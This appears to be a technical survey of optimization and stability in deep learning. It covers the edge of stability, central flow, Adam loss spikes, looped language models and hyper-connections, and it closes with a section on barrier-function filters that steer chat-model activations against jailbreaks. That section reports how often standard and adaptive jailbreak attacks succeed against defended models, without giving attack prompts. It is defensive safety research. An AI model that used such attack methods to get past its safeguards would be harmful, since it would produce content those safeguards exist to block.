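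However, with cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers, the sharpness typically drops late in training. Networks also sharpen less if they are very wide or shallow, or if the task is easy. Nobody has yet fully explained why progressive sharpening happens.

Classical linear analysis predicts divergence because it replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation at the current weights. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so if that curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, the oscillation grows forever. In a real network, the curvature depends on the weights. Linear analysis correctly predicts that the oscillation will start and how fast it will grow at first, but not what happens once the oscillation moves the weights to where the curvature is different.

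### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the missing mechanism in the next term of the approximation. Suppose that the weights sit at a distance $x$ from a reference point $\bar w$ along the steepest direction $u$, and write $S$ for the sharpness. The gradient there is approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + xS\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S.$$

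The term $xS\,u$ changes sign whenever the weights cross the valley, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The term with $x^2$ is the same on both sides and does not cancel. Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, this term pushes the weights along $-\nabla S$, which reduces the sharpness. A larger oscillation therefore reduces the sharpness faster.

Let $x_t$ be the oscillation at step $t$ and $y_t$ the excess sharpness, so that $S \approx 2/\eta + y_t$. Damian and colleagues derive the pair of equations

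$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\Big(\alpha - \beta\,\frac{x_t^2}{2}\Big).$$

Here $\alpha = -\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$ measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and $\beta = \|\nabla S\|^2$ measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. When the sharpness is 210 and $\eta = 0.01$, $y_t$ is 10 and the first equation again gives the factor of −1.1. Together the equations produce a four-stage cycle.

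1. *Progressive sharpening.* While $x$ is small, the sharpness rises by about $\eta\alpha$ per step.
2. *Blow-up.* Once $y$ is positive, the size of $x$ grows by a factor of $1+\eta y$ at each step.
3. *Self-stabilization.* When the size of $x$ passes $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, the $x^2$ term outweighs $\alpha$ and the sharpness begins to fall.
4. *Return to stability.* Once $y$ is negative, $x$ shrinks, and when it is small enough the sharpness starts to rise again.

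The cycle surrounds an equilibrium at which $y = 0$ and the weights jump back and forth across the valley with constant amplitude $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$. In a continuous-time version of the equations, Damian and colleagues found a quantity that stays constant along every trajectory, so the trajectories are closed loops. The equilibrium is therefore Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable, like a frictionless pendulum hanging straight down. The loops are not limit cycles, because each has others right next to it. In their experiments on real networks, the cycles died down after a few repetitions, and the oscillation settled at the predicted amplitude. The simplified equations explain why training does not diverge, but they leave out whatever damps the cycle.

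Damian and colleagues also prove that, for a limited number of steps, gradient descent stays close to a path that minimizes the loss subject to $S \le 2/\eta$. The proof assumes progressive sharpening and allows only one unstable direction. The predictions fit well in tests on two small image networks and a two-layer Transformer. When several directions became unstable together, the measured dynamics looked much more chaotic. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function with the same behaviour. They rigorously analysed a large local region of starting points and explained why the final sharpness ends up just below $2/\eta$.

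Self-stabilization can fail if the initial sharpness is far above $2/\eta$, because the weights may diverge before the feedback can lower the sharpness. Damian and colleagues suggest that this is why engineers can train with a larger step size if they increase it gradually at the beginning, which is called warm-up. Each small increase leaves the sharpness only slightly above the new threshold, where the feedback can still bring it down.

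### The central flow

The details of the oscillation are hard to follow when several directions are unstable, but they may not matter much for where training ends up. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average the oscillation away. Over a short stretch of training, $x$ averages to zero but $x^2$ does not. With one unstable direction, the averaged weights therefore follow

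$$\dot w = -\eta\Big[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\Big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$ and time counts steps. The value of $\sigma^2$ comes from an observation. Since the sharpness of real networks stays near $2/\eta$, Cohen and colleagues choose the only value that would hold it there:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla L)}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

This equals $2\alpha/\beta$, the square of the equilibrium amplitude in the four-stage model. The resulting smooth path is called the *central flow*. Below the threshold, it is the same as gradient flow. At the threshold, it drops the part of the descent direction that would raise the sharpness further, so the weights move along the boundary of the region where $S \le 2/\eta$. A more general version replaces $\sigma^2$ with a matrix and can hold several eigenvalues at the threshold at once.

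Under the central flow, the loss is again a Lyapunov function. Removing one component of the downhill direction can slow the descent but cannot reverse it, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss along the central flow never rises. The average loss measured during training is higher by about $\sigma^2/\eta$, because the actual weights are up on the walls of the valley. Changes in the oscillation can therefore make the measured loss rise while the loss along the central flow falls. The region where $S \le 2/\eta$ is also forward invariant under the central flow, whereas gradient descent repeatedly leaves it and returns.

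Cohen and colleagues tested these predictions on six kinds of network, including a vision Transformer and a Mamba sequence model. The real weights generally stayed close to the central flow but moved much farther from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the oscillation along each unstable direction. It was less accurate at larger step sizes, with cross-entropy loss, and with activation functions that have a kink, such as ReLU.

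At very large step sizes, real training sometimes diverged partway through, but the central flow never did. The proof that the loss falls is therefore useful only while the real weights stay near the flow. The evidence that they do is experimental and comes from small networks on small datasets, because the flow takes a lot of computation.

### Later models of the oscillation

Because the central flow holds the sharpness at $2/\eta$ by construction, it cannot explain how the sharpness gets there. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, removes the constraint. The model has three linked equations, for the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its amplitude $x$. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, the direction turns towards the steepest one, and the amplitude follows

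$$\dot x = \Big(S - \frac{2}{\eta}\Big)x,$$

with time measured so that one training step lasts $\eta$. The feedback of the four stages then emerges from the equations.

Edge Flow and the central flow differ when a network first reaches the edge of stability. The sharpness of a real network overshoots $2/\eta$ and swings around it before settling. Edge Flow reproduces these swings, though not their exact timing, while in the central flow the sharpness stops rising at $2/\eta$. Later in training the two models nearly coincide, and in Marion's comparison they stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent.

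Edge Flow also suggests a cause for the jump in the loss at the onset. The amplitude responds late to the rising sharpness, then grows so fast that the centre turns abruptly. In simulations with a small three-layer network, Marion suppressed the jump by computing the turn in finer steps, and reduced it by starting from a larger oscillation, so that the feedback began sooner. Marion proposes adding a little noise along the steepest direction to start the feedback sooner in large training runs, but has not tried it at that scale.

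The derivation of the central flow was heuristic. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) looked for conditions under which the flow becomes exact. Berthier writes the loss as $g + \varepsilon h$, where $g$ is a steep valley, $h$ is a gentle slope along its floor and $\varepsilon$ is small. Three timescales then separate. The weights cross the valley at every step, the sharpness rises and falls over about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ steps, and the weights travel along the valley over about $1/\varepsilon$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, these timescales are 1 step, about 100 steps and about 10,000 steps. As $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, the path of gradient descent tends to the central flow.

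Berthier's method matches terms of equal size without bounding what is left over, so the result is a well-supported conjecture rather than a theorem. Berthier must also assume that the limiting path stays where $S \le 2/\eta$, and notes that for some artificial losses this assumption fails and the central flow's prediction is wrong. The same analysis accounts for the damping missing from the four-stage equations. In a minimal example, the damping comes from an extra cubic term in the loss and acts on the slowest timescale. With several unstable directions, the fluctuations persist.

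By late 2026 researchers had several continuous models of the same process. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, connect two of them. Rod flow, their own earlier model, treats two consecutive sets of weights as the ends of a moving rod. They derive both flows from a single function of two sets of weights, $w$ and $w'$:

$$A(w,w') = L(w) + L(w') - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|w-w'\|^2.$$

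Its derivatives are zero when $w' = w - \eta\nabla L(w)$ and $w = w' - \eta\nabla L(w')$, so its stationary points are exactly where gradient descent either stays put or alternates between two sets of weights. Rod flow averages over the jumps from one step to the next. The central flow also averages over the slower rise and fall of the sharpness, so it misses the swings at the onset. The new derivation also corrects an error that prevented the original rod flow from following training through the onset. Regis and Chewi extend both models to Adam, which engineers commonly use to train Transformers.

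### Loss spikes under Adam

Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. It does so with two running averages, $m$ of the gradient $g$ and $v$ of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

Leaving aside small corrections, each weight then moves by $-\eta\,m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, so the state of training includes $m$ and $v$ as well as the weights. The *preconditioned curvature*, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after dividing each row by the corresponding $\sqrt{v}$, has to stay below a threshold. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, 2022) found that full-batch training with Adam typically brings this quantity to $38/\eta$ when $\beta_1 = 0.9$. The number 38 is $2(1+\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1)$, the threshold for a quadratic when the optimizer averages its gradients in this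 way.

Since $v$ changes during training, the preconditioned curvature can cross the threshold even if the Hessian stays constant. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows this on the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Plain gradient descent converges on this loss for any step size below 2. With Adam, even at much smaller step sizes, the loss fell steadily and then shot up, each time just after $\eta/\sqrt v$ reached about 38.

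The spike happens because $v$ responds too slowly. As the loss falls, the gradients shrink, $v$ shrinks after them, and the preconditioned curvature rises past the threshold. The gradients then start to grow. A larger $v$ would shorten the steps and restore stability, but $v$ rises only when the squared gradient exceeds it. Until then, $v$ keeps decaying by nearly the factor $\beta_2$ per step, even while the gradients grow.

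In one run with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the curvature crossed the threshold at step 782, but $v$ started rising only at step 845. At that rate of decay, the preconditioned curvature grows by about 37% in 63 steps, which gives the instability time to build up. When Bai and colleagues lowered $\beta_2$ to 0.5 and $\beta_1$ to 0.6, $v$ followed the gradients closely, and they saw only the mild oscillation of the edge of stability. They divide a full spike into five stages.

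| Stage | Second-moment estimate $v$ | Preconditioned curvature | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stable decrease | No abnormality | Below the threshold | Falls |
| 2. Preconditioner decay | Shrinks with the gradients | Rises towards the threshold | Falls |
| 3. Spike onset | Responds too slowly to growing gradients | Stays above the threshold | Shoots up |
| 4. Preconditioner growth | Grows once the gradients are large enough | Falls | High |
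| 5. Recovery | Large enough to restore stability | Below the threshold | Falls again |

They prove that this sequence occurs for the one-dimensional quadratic with $\beta_1 = 0$, and that in the same setting common schedules for shrinking the step size cannot keep Adam stable throughout if $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1.

In a network with many weights, crossing the threshold does not produce a spike at once, because the gradient may point mostly along stable directions. Bai and colleagues therefore use a more specific predictor. For plain gradient descent with Hessian $H$, one step changes the loss by about $-\eta\|g\|^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2 g^\top H g$, which is positive only if

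$$\frac{g^\top H g}{\|g\|^2} > \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

The left side is the curvature in the direction of the gradient. For Adam, the preconditioned Hessian replaces the Hessian, scaled so that the threshold is again $2/\eta$. In a small network that learned a sum of two sine waves, the largest eigenvalue exceeded the threshold at ten steps, but the loss spiked only seven times, and each time the curvature in the gradient direction was also above the threshold. In another small network, the largest eigenvalue crossed the threshold at step 179, and the spike began at step 184, when the curvature in the gradient direction crossed it as well.

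They then studied a Transformer language model with about 10 million parameters, which had seven spikes during training. Random sampling of the data made the predictor noisy, so they required it to exceed the threshold for three consecutive steps. This test matched all seven spikes. However, the test for a given step also uses the next step, so it detects a spike as it starts and gives little advance warning. Their largest model had 187 million parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They examined one of its spikes in detail and found the same pattern. Lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 made spikes rarer, and many developers of large language models already use 0.95 or less.

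These tests are good evidence that a slow $v$ can cause spikes in real training. The evidence that it causes most spikes in the largest models is weaker, because measuring the curvature takes a lot of compute beyond about 200 million parameters. Bai and colleagues expect changes in the Hessian to contribute at that scale, and some architectures also cause instability by amplifying signals from layer to layer.

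### Random batches and the trained model

Most practical training is *stochastic*, estimating each gradient from a small random batch of the data. Part of the account still applies. Larger steps and smaller batches lead to lower sharpness, and random noise can reduce curvature much as the oscillation does. In their 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues also found that a stochastic update sometimes raises and sometimes lowers the expected loss, even where a smaller step would consistently lower it. This behavior resembles the edge of stability.

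In stochastic training, the sharpness need not settle at $2/\eta$ or any other fixed value, though the behavior becomes more like that of full-batch training as the batch size grows. Damian and colleagues consider how to define stability in this case an open question. The central flow also has no stochastic version, and Cohen and colleagues are unsure whether the weights oscillate around any deterministic path.

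Even for full batches, these results describe the optimizer's path through weight space. The state consists of the weights and the optimizer's running averages, and training loss is the only measure of the network's performance in the equations. The path can affect the finished model. For example, Damian and colleagues found that larger step sizes gave better results on new data in one standard setting. The central flow theory shows that the step size limits the sharpness, but because it treats the loss as a black box, it doesn't show how that limit changes what the network learns.

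## Language models that loop their layers or widen their residual stream

While a trained language model processes a text, its weights stay fixed, but its internal activations change from layer to layer. A Transformer keeps one vector of activations for each token. Each layer computes a correction from these vectors and adds it to them:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l).$$

Engineers call this running total the *residual stream*. If we treat the layer number $l$ as time, the residual stream is the state and the layers define the update rule.

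The analogy is loose for an ordinary Transformer. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and the process stops after a few dozen steps. The analogy fits a *looped* model much better. Such a model sends the activations through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding weights. Because the rule is the same on every pass, it makes sense to ask whether the state settles down, cycles or grows without limit.

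### The linear part of a loop

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) used this view in *Parcae* to find out why looped models often fail in training. In the models they study, a *prelude* turns the text into a representation $e$. The looped block then updates a state $h$, which starts as random noise, and reads $e$ again on every pass. After $T$ passes, a *coda* turns $h$ into predictions. $T$ varies randomly during training so that the model learns to work at different depths.

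At the start of each pass, the model combines the state and the input into $W_1h_t + W_2e$. The layers in the block only add corrections to this sum, so the whole pass has the form

$$h_{t+1} = Ah_t + Be + N(h_t, e),$$

with $A = W_1$, $B = W_2$ and all the corrections collected in $N$. This equation is exact. Prairie and colleagues then drop $N$, which is a drastic step, since $N$ contains all the attention between tokens. What remains is a linear system, and repeating it gives

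$$h_t = A^th_0 + (I + A + \dots + A^{t-1})Be.$$

If the spectral radius $\rho(A)$ is below 1, the state converges to $(I-A)^{-1}Be$, an equilibrium that depends on the text but not on the initial noise. If $\rho(A)$ is above 1, the state grows exponentially from almost every starting point.

Neither of the two earlier designs guarantees the condition. One adds the input to the state, so $A = B = I$ and $h_t = h_0 + te$. This system is *marginally stable* because its eigenvalues are all 1, and a constant input makes the state grow by the same amount on every pass. The other design joins $h$ and $e$ into one vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix. $A$ can then be any matrix, so training can push $\rho(A)$ above 1.

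The remedy in Parcae starts from the continuous system $\dot h = A_ch + B_ce$, where $A_c$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $-e^{a_i}$. The numbers $a_i$ are learned, but the entries are negative whatever values they take. Moving this system forward by a learned positive time step $\Delta_i$ gives the discrete matrix its diagonal entries,

$$A_{ii} = \exp(-\Delta_i e^{a_i}),$$

which always lie strictly between 0 and 1. With $a_i = 0$ and $\Delta_i = 0.5$, for example, the entry is 0.61. The condition therefore holds by construction throughout training. It does not set a minimum speed of convergence, however. An entry of 0.99 is allowed, and a displacement in that coordinate of the linear system would take 69 passes to halve.

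Prairie and colleagues call $\rho$ the "spectral norm", but their condition concerns eigenvalues, so they mean the spectral radius. The spectral norm, written $\|A\|$ below, is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector in one application. The two are equal for Parcae's diagonal matrix, but the norm of a general matrix can be much larger than its spectral radius, as in the earlier example of temporary growth.

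### Training with and without the constraint

The constraint made training much less sensitive to the learning rate. Prairie and colleagues tried five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001, and Parcae, the constrained model, converged at all of them. The unconstrained looped model converged only at 0.0002. A version that also normalized its residual stream, a common remedy, converged only at 0.0002 and 0.0004.

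They also tracked $\rho(A)$ in the unconstrained model. The runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of at least 1, while those that converged stayed below 1. This is only a correlation, since a run that is already failing might distort $A$. In a more convincing experiment, they converted a Transformer with 140 million parameters into a looped model, which diverged in training. It converged when they constrained $A$ and changed nothing else.

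Even with the constraint, models with 350 million parameters had loss spikes, which coincided with unusually large jumps in the state on the final pass. Giving each text in a batch its own random number of passes eliminated these spikes. Other spikes appeared after about 170,000 training steps, and normalizing $e$ prevented them.

With all these changes, Parcae had up to 6.3% lower perplexity than earlier looped models of the same size trained on the same data. (Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better.) This gain came from the whole design, not just the constraint. Extra passes after training lowered the loss exponentially towards a floor, with the improvement levelling off near the average number of passes used in training. A state that converges would produce this pattern, because further passes have no effect once it stops changing.

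### What trained loops do

Other looped models satisfy the condition without a constraint that enforces it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) reports $\rho(A)$ for three ordinary language models that other researchers had converted into looped models: 0.48 for Llama, 0.45 for TinyLlama and 0.52 for OLMo-2. It also reports 0.24 for Huginn, which was trained as a looped model from the start, but Huginn normalizes its residual stream, so the equation with $A$ does not strictly apply to it.

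Initialization partly explains this. Blayney and colleagues prove that a standard random initialization gives $\rho(A) < 1$ with probability approaching 1 as the vectors' dimension grows. With Xavier initialization, the usual choice, the spectral radius starts at about 0.82 and the norm at about 1.63, so a single application of $A$ can still stretch some vectors by about 63%.

They also ran the nonlinear models themselves for 128 passes on 256 school mathematics problems and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. Huginn, the converted Llama and Parcae converged quickly. Each layer in the loop approached its own fixed point, so the activations came to follow the same closed path on every pass. A fourth model, Ouro, which does not read its input again after the first pass, kept drifting. In earlier tests that they cite, Ouro's performance got worse when it ran for more passes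 than it had in training.

In untrained models that lacked the repeated input, the state sometimes grew so large that each new correction barely changed its direction. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so these runs appeared to converge even though the length of the state was increasing without limit.

The best evidence that $A$ matters comes from an experiment by Blayney and colleagues, who replaced Parcae's matrix with a single number $\rho$ times the identity. They trained models with $\rho$ from 0.25 to 1.0, using about eight passes on average and at most 16, then ran them for up to 128 passes. At $\rho = 1.0$, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose once the number of passes exceeded the trained range. At $\rho = 0.25$, the size of the state and the perplexity both stayed steady.

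### Why the linear part can predict the whole

It is not obvious that a condition on $A$ should work at all, since the derivation throws away nearly everything the model does. The likely reason is normalization. In Parcae and the converted models, the activations are rescaled to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward layer reads them. For fixed weights, this limits the total correction to some maximum $M$, however large the state becomes. If $\|A\| \le q < 1$, then

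$$\|h_t\| \le q^t\|h_0\| + \frac{\|Be\| + M}{1-q}.$$

This is an input-to-state bound that treats the nonlinear term as a bounded disturbance. A similar bound with a larger constant holds under the weaker condition that the spectral radius of $A$ is below 1. When the radius is above 1, a large enough state can grow faster than any bounded correction can shrink it. Whether the state can grow without bound therefore depends on $A$, and Prairie and colleagues set out to prevent such growth.

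A bounded state need not converge, though. Take a state with a single coordinate and the rule

$$h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t - 2\tanh(h_t).$$

The linear part halves the state on every pass, but from almost every starting point the state ends up alternating between about 1.03 and −1.03. The condition can also fail in a system that converges. Under $h_{t+1} = 1.2h_t - 0.5\tanh(h_t)$, the state converges to zero from every starting point within about 2.46 of zero and diverges only from points farther out.

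Stability near an equilibrium depends on the spectral radius of the derivative of the whole rule, $A + \partial N/\partial h$. Blayney and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of this derivative in untrained 12-layer models. With the usual normalization, reading the input on every pass moved the eigenvalues inside the unit circle. With Ouro's arrangement of normalization, the loop was unstable even when it read the input on every pass. They acknowledge that there is little theory of when looped Transformers are stable.

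Marginal stability, the case $A = I$, is evidently tolerable over a small, fixed number of passes. Every layer of an ordinary Transformer has this linear part, and such models train well. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, also trained a looped model with 730 million parameters that always made eight passes, carried its state unchanged from one pass to the next and never read the input again. It reached respectable scores. Replacing this direct link between passes with Parcae's stable diagonal one raised the score on a set of varied reasoning tasks from 48.3 to 54.9 but lowered it on competition mathematics from 32.8 to 29.2.

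### Several streams instead of one

*Hyper-connections*, a design from 2024, raise a similar problem in models that do not loop. They replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, usually four. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams, each layer computes

$$X_{l+1} = H_lX_l + b_lF_l(a_lX_l).$$

The weights $a_l$ combine the streams into one input of normal width, $b_l$ distributes the layer's output back among the streams, and the matrix $H_l$ mixes the streams directly. Raschka explains in an online guide that this gives the model a richer residual pathway without widening the compute-heavy attention and feed-forward layers.

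Without the nonlinear term, the signal that reaches layer $L$ is $H_{L-1}\cdots H_1H_0X_0$. The matrices differ from layer to layer, so their spectral radii no longer settle the matter. Consider

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have spectral radius 0, and applying either one twice gives zero, but alternating them multiplies one coordinate by 4 every two layers. The spectral norm of a product is never larger than the product of the spectral norms, so bounding each layer's norm also bounds the norm of the product. The papers on hyper-connections use the term "spectral norm" correctly, and it is the right quantity for their purpose.

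In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that the mixing matrices greatly amplified signals in a 27-billion-parameter model they trained at DeepSeek. At around step 12,000, the loss surged and the gradients became unstable. To measure amplification, they multiplied the mixing matrices across layers and took the largest row sum of absolute values for forward signals and the largest such column sum for gradients. Amplification peaked at about 3,000, compared with 1 for a single ordinary stream. With four streams, either sum is within a factor of two of the spectral norm, so the choice of measure doesn't explain such a large value.

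Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes every $H_l$ *doubly stochastic*, meaning that its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Permutation matrices only reorder the streams, which preserves length, so a weighted average of them has norm at most 1. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the same bound holds for the product of the $H_l$ over any number of layers.

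The model only approximates this form, by making all entries positive and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The measured amplification fell from about 3,000 to at most about 1.6, whereas an exact constraint would give 1. The loss surge disappeared, and the final loss was 0.021 lower than with a single ordinary stream.

A doubly stochastic matrix leaves the average of the streams unchanged, so its norm is exactly 1. It is therefore not a contraction, and Parcae's constraint would rule it out. In Parcae, the old state can fade because the model receives the input again on every pass. A network with hyper-connections receives the text only once, and halving the signal at each of 61 layers would leave less than a billionth of a billionth of it.

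DeepSeek adopted mHC with four streams in both of its V4 models. The larger one has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the company's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

### Matrices that hardly mix

In *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Liu, Zhang and Li (2026) suggest that training with mHC and two variants may have been stable because the streams barely mixed. They examined the matrices that the three methods had learned in a 28-layer model. The largest entry in each row was typically between 0.9 and 1 and usually lay on the diagonal, so the matrices were close to the identity. The streams also resembled one another about as much as in a model whose matrices were fixed at the identity.

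They blame the constraint, because doubly stochastic mixing preserves the average of the streams but tends to shrink the differences between them. If two streams each pass a tenth of their content to the other, their difference falls by 20% per layer, and after 61 layers about a millionth of it remains. A model can avoid this loss by hardly mixing the streams. Liu and colleagues propose keeping the norm at 1 while allowing negative entries, so that the model can mix streams and still preserve their differences.

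Initialization is another possible explanation. In experiments with an exact version of the constraint, *cmHC* (2026) found that the matrices stayed close to whichever permutation they started near, even when it was not the identity. They seem to stay near their starting point rather than being attracted to the identity. As a remedy, the paper proposes forcing some mixing, but only in the early layers, because even slight mixing in every layer made the streams hard to tell apart.

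*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how much the mixing contributes, using models with 15 billion parameters and scores averaged over five benchmarks.

| Residual pathway | Average score |
|---|---|
| One ordinary stream | 52.4 |
| Four streams, doubly stochastic mixing | 55.0 |
| Four streams, no mixing | 55.4 |
| Four streams, unconstrained mixing | 56.2 |

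Most of the benefit remained when the streams did not mix, as long as the model could learn how each layer reads from them and writes to them. Unconstrained mixing scored highest, but Zhang and colleagues rejected it because it risked amplification in larger models. Preventing mixing by fixing $H_l = I$ removes that risk entirely and takes less computation. Tencent has used this simpler version in a preview of its Hy4 model.

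### The part that the constraint leaves out

The limit on $H_l$ does not cover the layers themselves. The analysis in *cmHC* makes this explicit by approximating each layer's contribution with a matrix $C_l$, so that

$$X_{l+1} \approx (H_l + C_l)X_l.$$

Even if $H_l$ has norm 1, the sum can have a norm of up to $1 + \|C_l\|$. If $\|C_l\|$ were 0.1 at every layer, the bound would allow 335-fold growth over 61 layers. Actual growth could be much smaller, but the constraint on $H_l$ does not rule out growth that large.

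Zhang and colleagues found a case where the constraint was not enough. As a stress test, they trained models with 230 billion parameters at ten times the normal learning rate. The size of the gradient spiked to about 1.9 million with mHC but stayed bounded in the versions without mixing.

DeepSeek's V4 models had repeated loss spikes at the normal learning rate too, despite mHC, and returning to an earlier checkpoint did not stop them from recurring. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the *mixture-of-experts* layers, where a router sends each token to a few of several hundred small networks called experts. These layers are part of $F_l$, which the constraint does not apply to. The engineers kept training stable by limiting the size of certain activations in these layers and, after a spike, temporarily using slightly older weights to choose the experts. They report that they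 do not yet fully understand why either change works.

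## Barrier filters that keep generated text inside a safe set

Several groups now use barrier functions to try to control what a model writes, much as engineers use them to filter unsafe commands to a machine. Limits on how fast the model's activations can grow do not control this content. The groups treat the activations as the state and train a classifier to score each state as safe or unsafe. When the computation is about to leave the set of states scored as safe, a filter changes the activations just enough to prevent it.

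### The smallest permitted change

Let $x$ be the state and $h(x)$ a score that is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. Let $u_0$ be the motion the model would make on its own, and $u$ the motion after the filter has acted, so that $\dot x = u$. The barrier condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, with $\alpha(h) = ah$, is then

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot u \ge -a\,h(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

At any given state this is a linear inequality in $u$. Among all the motions that satisfy it, the filter chooses the one closest to the default:

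$$\min_u \|u - u_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot u \ge -a\,h(x).$$

Problems of this form, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, are called *quadratic programs*. With a single constraint the answer is a formula. If $u_0$ already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest permitted motion lies straight along the gradient of $h$:

$$u = u_0 + \frac{s}{\|\nabla h\|^2}\,\nabla h, \qquad s = \max\big(0,\; -a h - \nabla h\cdot u_0\big).$$

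Here $s$ is the amount by which the default falls short.

For example, in one dimension with $h(x) = x$, $a = 0.5$ and steps of length 1, the condition requires the next state to be at least half the present one.

| Present state | Step the model proposes | Lowest permitted step | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | −0.6 | −0.125 | 0.125 |

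The filter passes the first step and shortens the other two. Without it, the state would have ended at −0.7.

This works because $h$ is a straight line. If $h(x) = 1 - x^2$ and $a = 1$, the formula at $x = 0.9$ permits a step of up to 0.106. The largest permitted step lands at 1.006, where $h$ is −0.011, just outside the safe set. A proof for continuous motion therefore does not necessarily hold for a computation that moves in steps.

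The formula also requires a score whose gradient is not close to zero, because the correction has size $s/\|\nabla h\|$ and can become very large where the score is nearly flat. A classifier with outputs between 0 and 1 is nearly flat wherever it is confident. For robot planning, *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) avoids this problem by training an unbounded signed score whose gradient does not vanish.

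### BarrierSteer

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) built such a filter, called BarrierSteer, for four open-weight chat models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The state is the activation vector at layer 20 for the current token, so each time step is one token.

The training data for the score came from responses to harmful requests, and an existing classifier labelled each response as safe or unsafe. Each token's state took the label of the whole response, which gave about 2.75 million labelled states per model. Four small neural networks learned scores from these states, and a state counts as safe if all four scores are non-negative. The filter combines the four scores into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of them.

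During generation, the filter does nothing while all scores are non-negative. When one turns negative, the filter sets $u_0$ to the change from the previous token's state to the current one, computes $u$, and replaces the current state with the previous state plus $u$. The remaining layers then run as usual and the model samples a token.

This differs from the textbook filter because it takes the slope and the score from the new state but measures the motion from the old one. Suppose a linear score with slope 1 was 0.5 at the previous token and is −0.5 now, with $a = 0.01$. The formula requires a motion of at least +0.005 from the old state, so the corrected score is 0.505, and even a very small $a$ cancels the whole unsafe move.

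Tran and colleagues prove that a correction reduces any violation of the merged score if a simple local model describes the step well. They say that the corrected state may still lie outside the safe set, and that the theorem applies to the learned scores, not to the text.

They tested the filter on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, using 320 behaviours for training and 80 others for evaluation. Nine standard attack methods disguised the requests. A tenth, adaptive attack optimized its prompts against the defended model and was not used in training. The table gives percentages without and with the filter.

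| Model | Standard attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | School mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

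The filter stops almost all standard attacks, but its results against adaptive attacks are much less consistent. On Gemma, an average of at least 53% of adaptive attacks still succeeded at each of the seven values of $a$ that Tran and colleagues tried, with large variation between training runs.

On Qwen, strengthening the steering by raising $a$ from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 25% to 3%. But the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56 to 38. The loss in mathematics was just as large at $a = 0.001$, so gentler steering would not recover it.

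The filter added only 2.4 milliseconds to each token it corrected, and a full set of responses took 12% longer to generate. SaP, an earlier method that uses linear scores and searches for each correction by gradient descent, nearly tripled the generation time.

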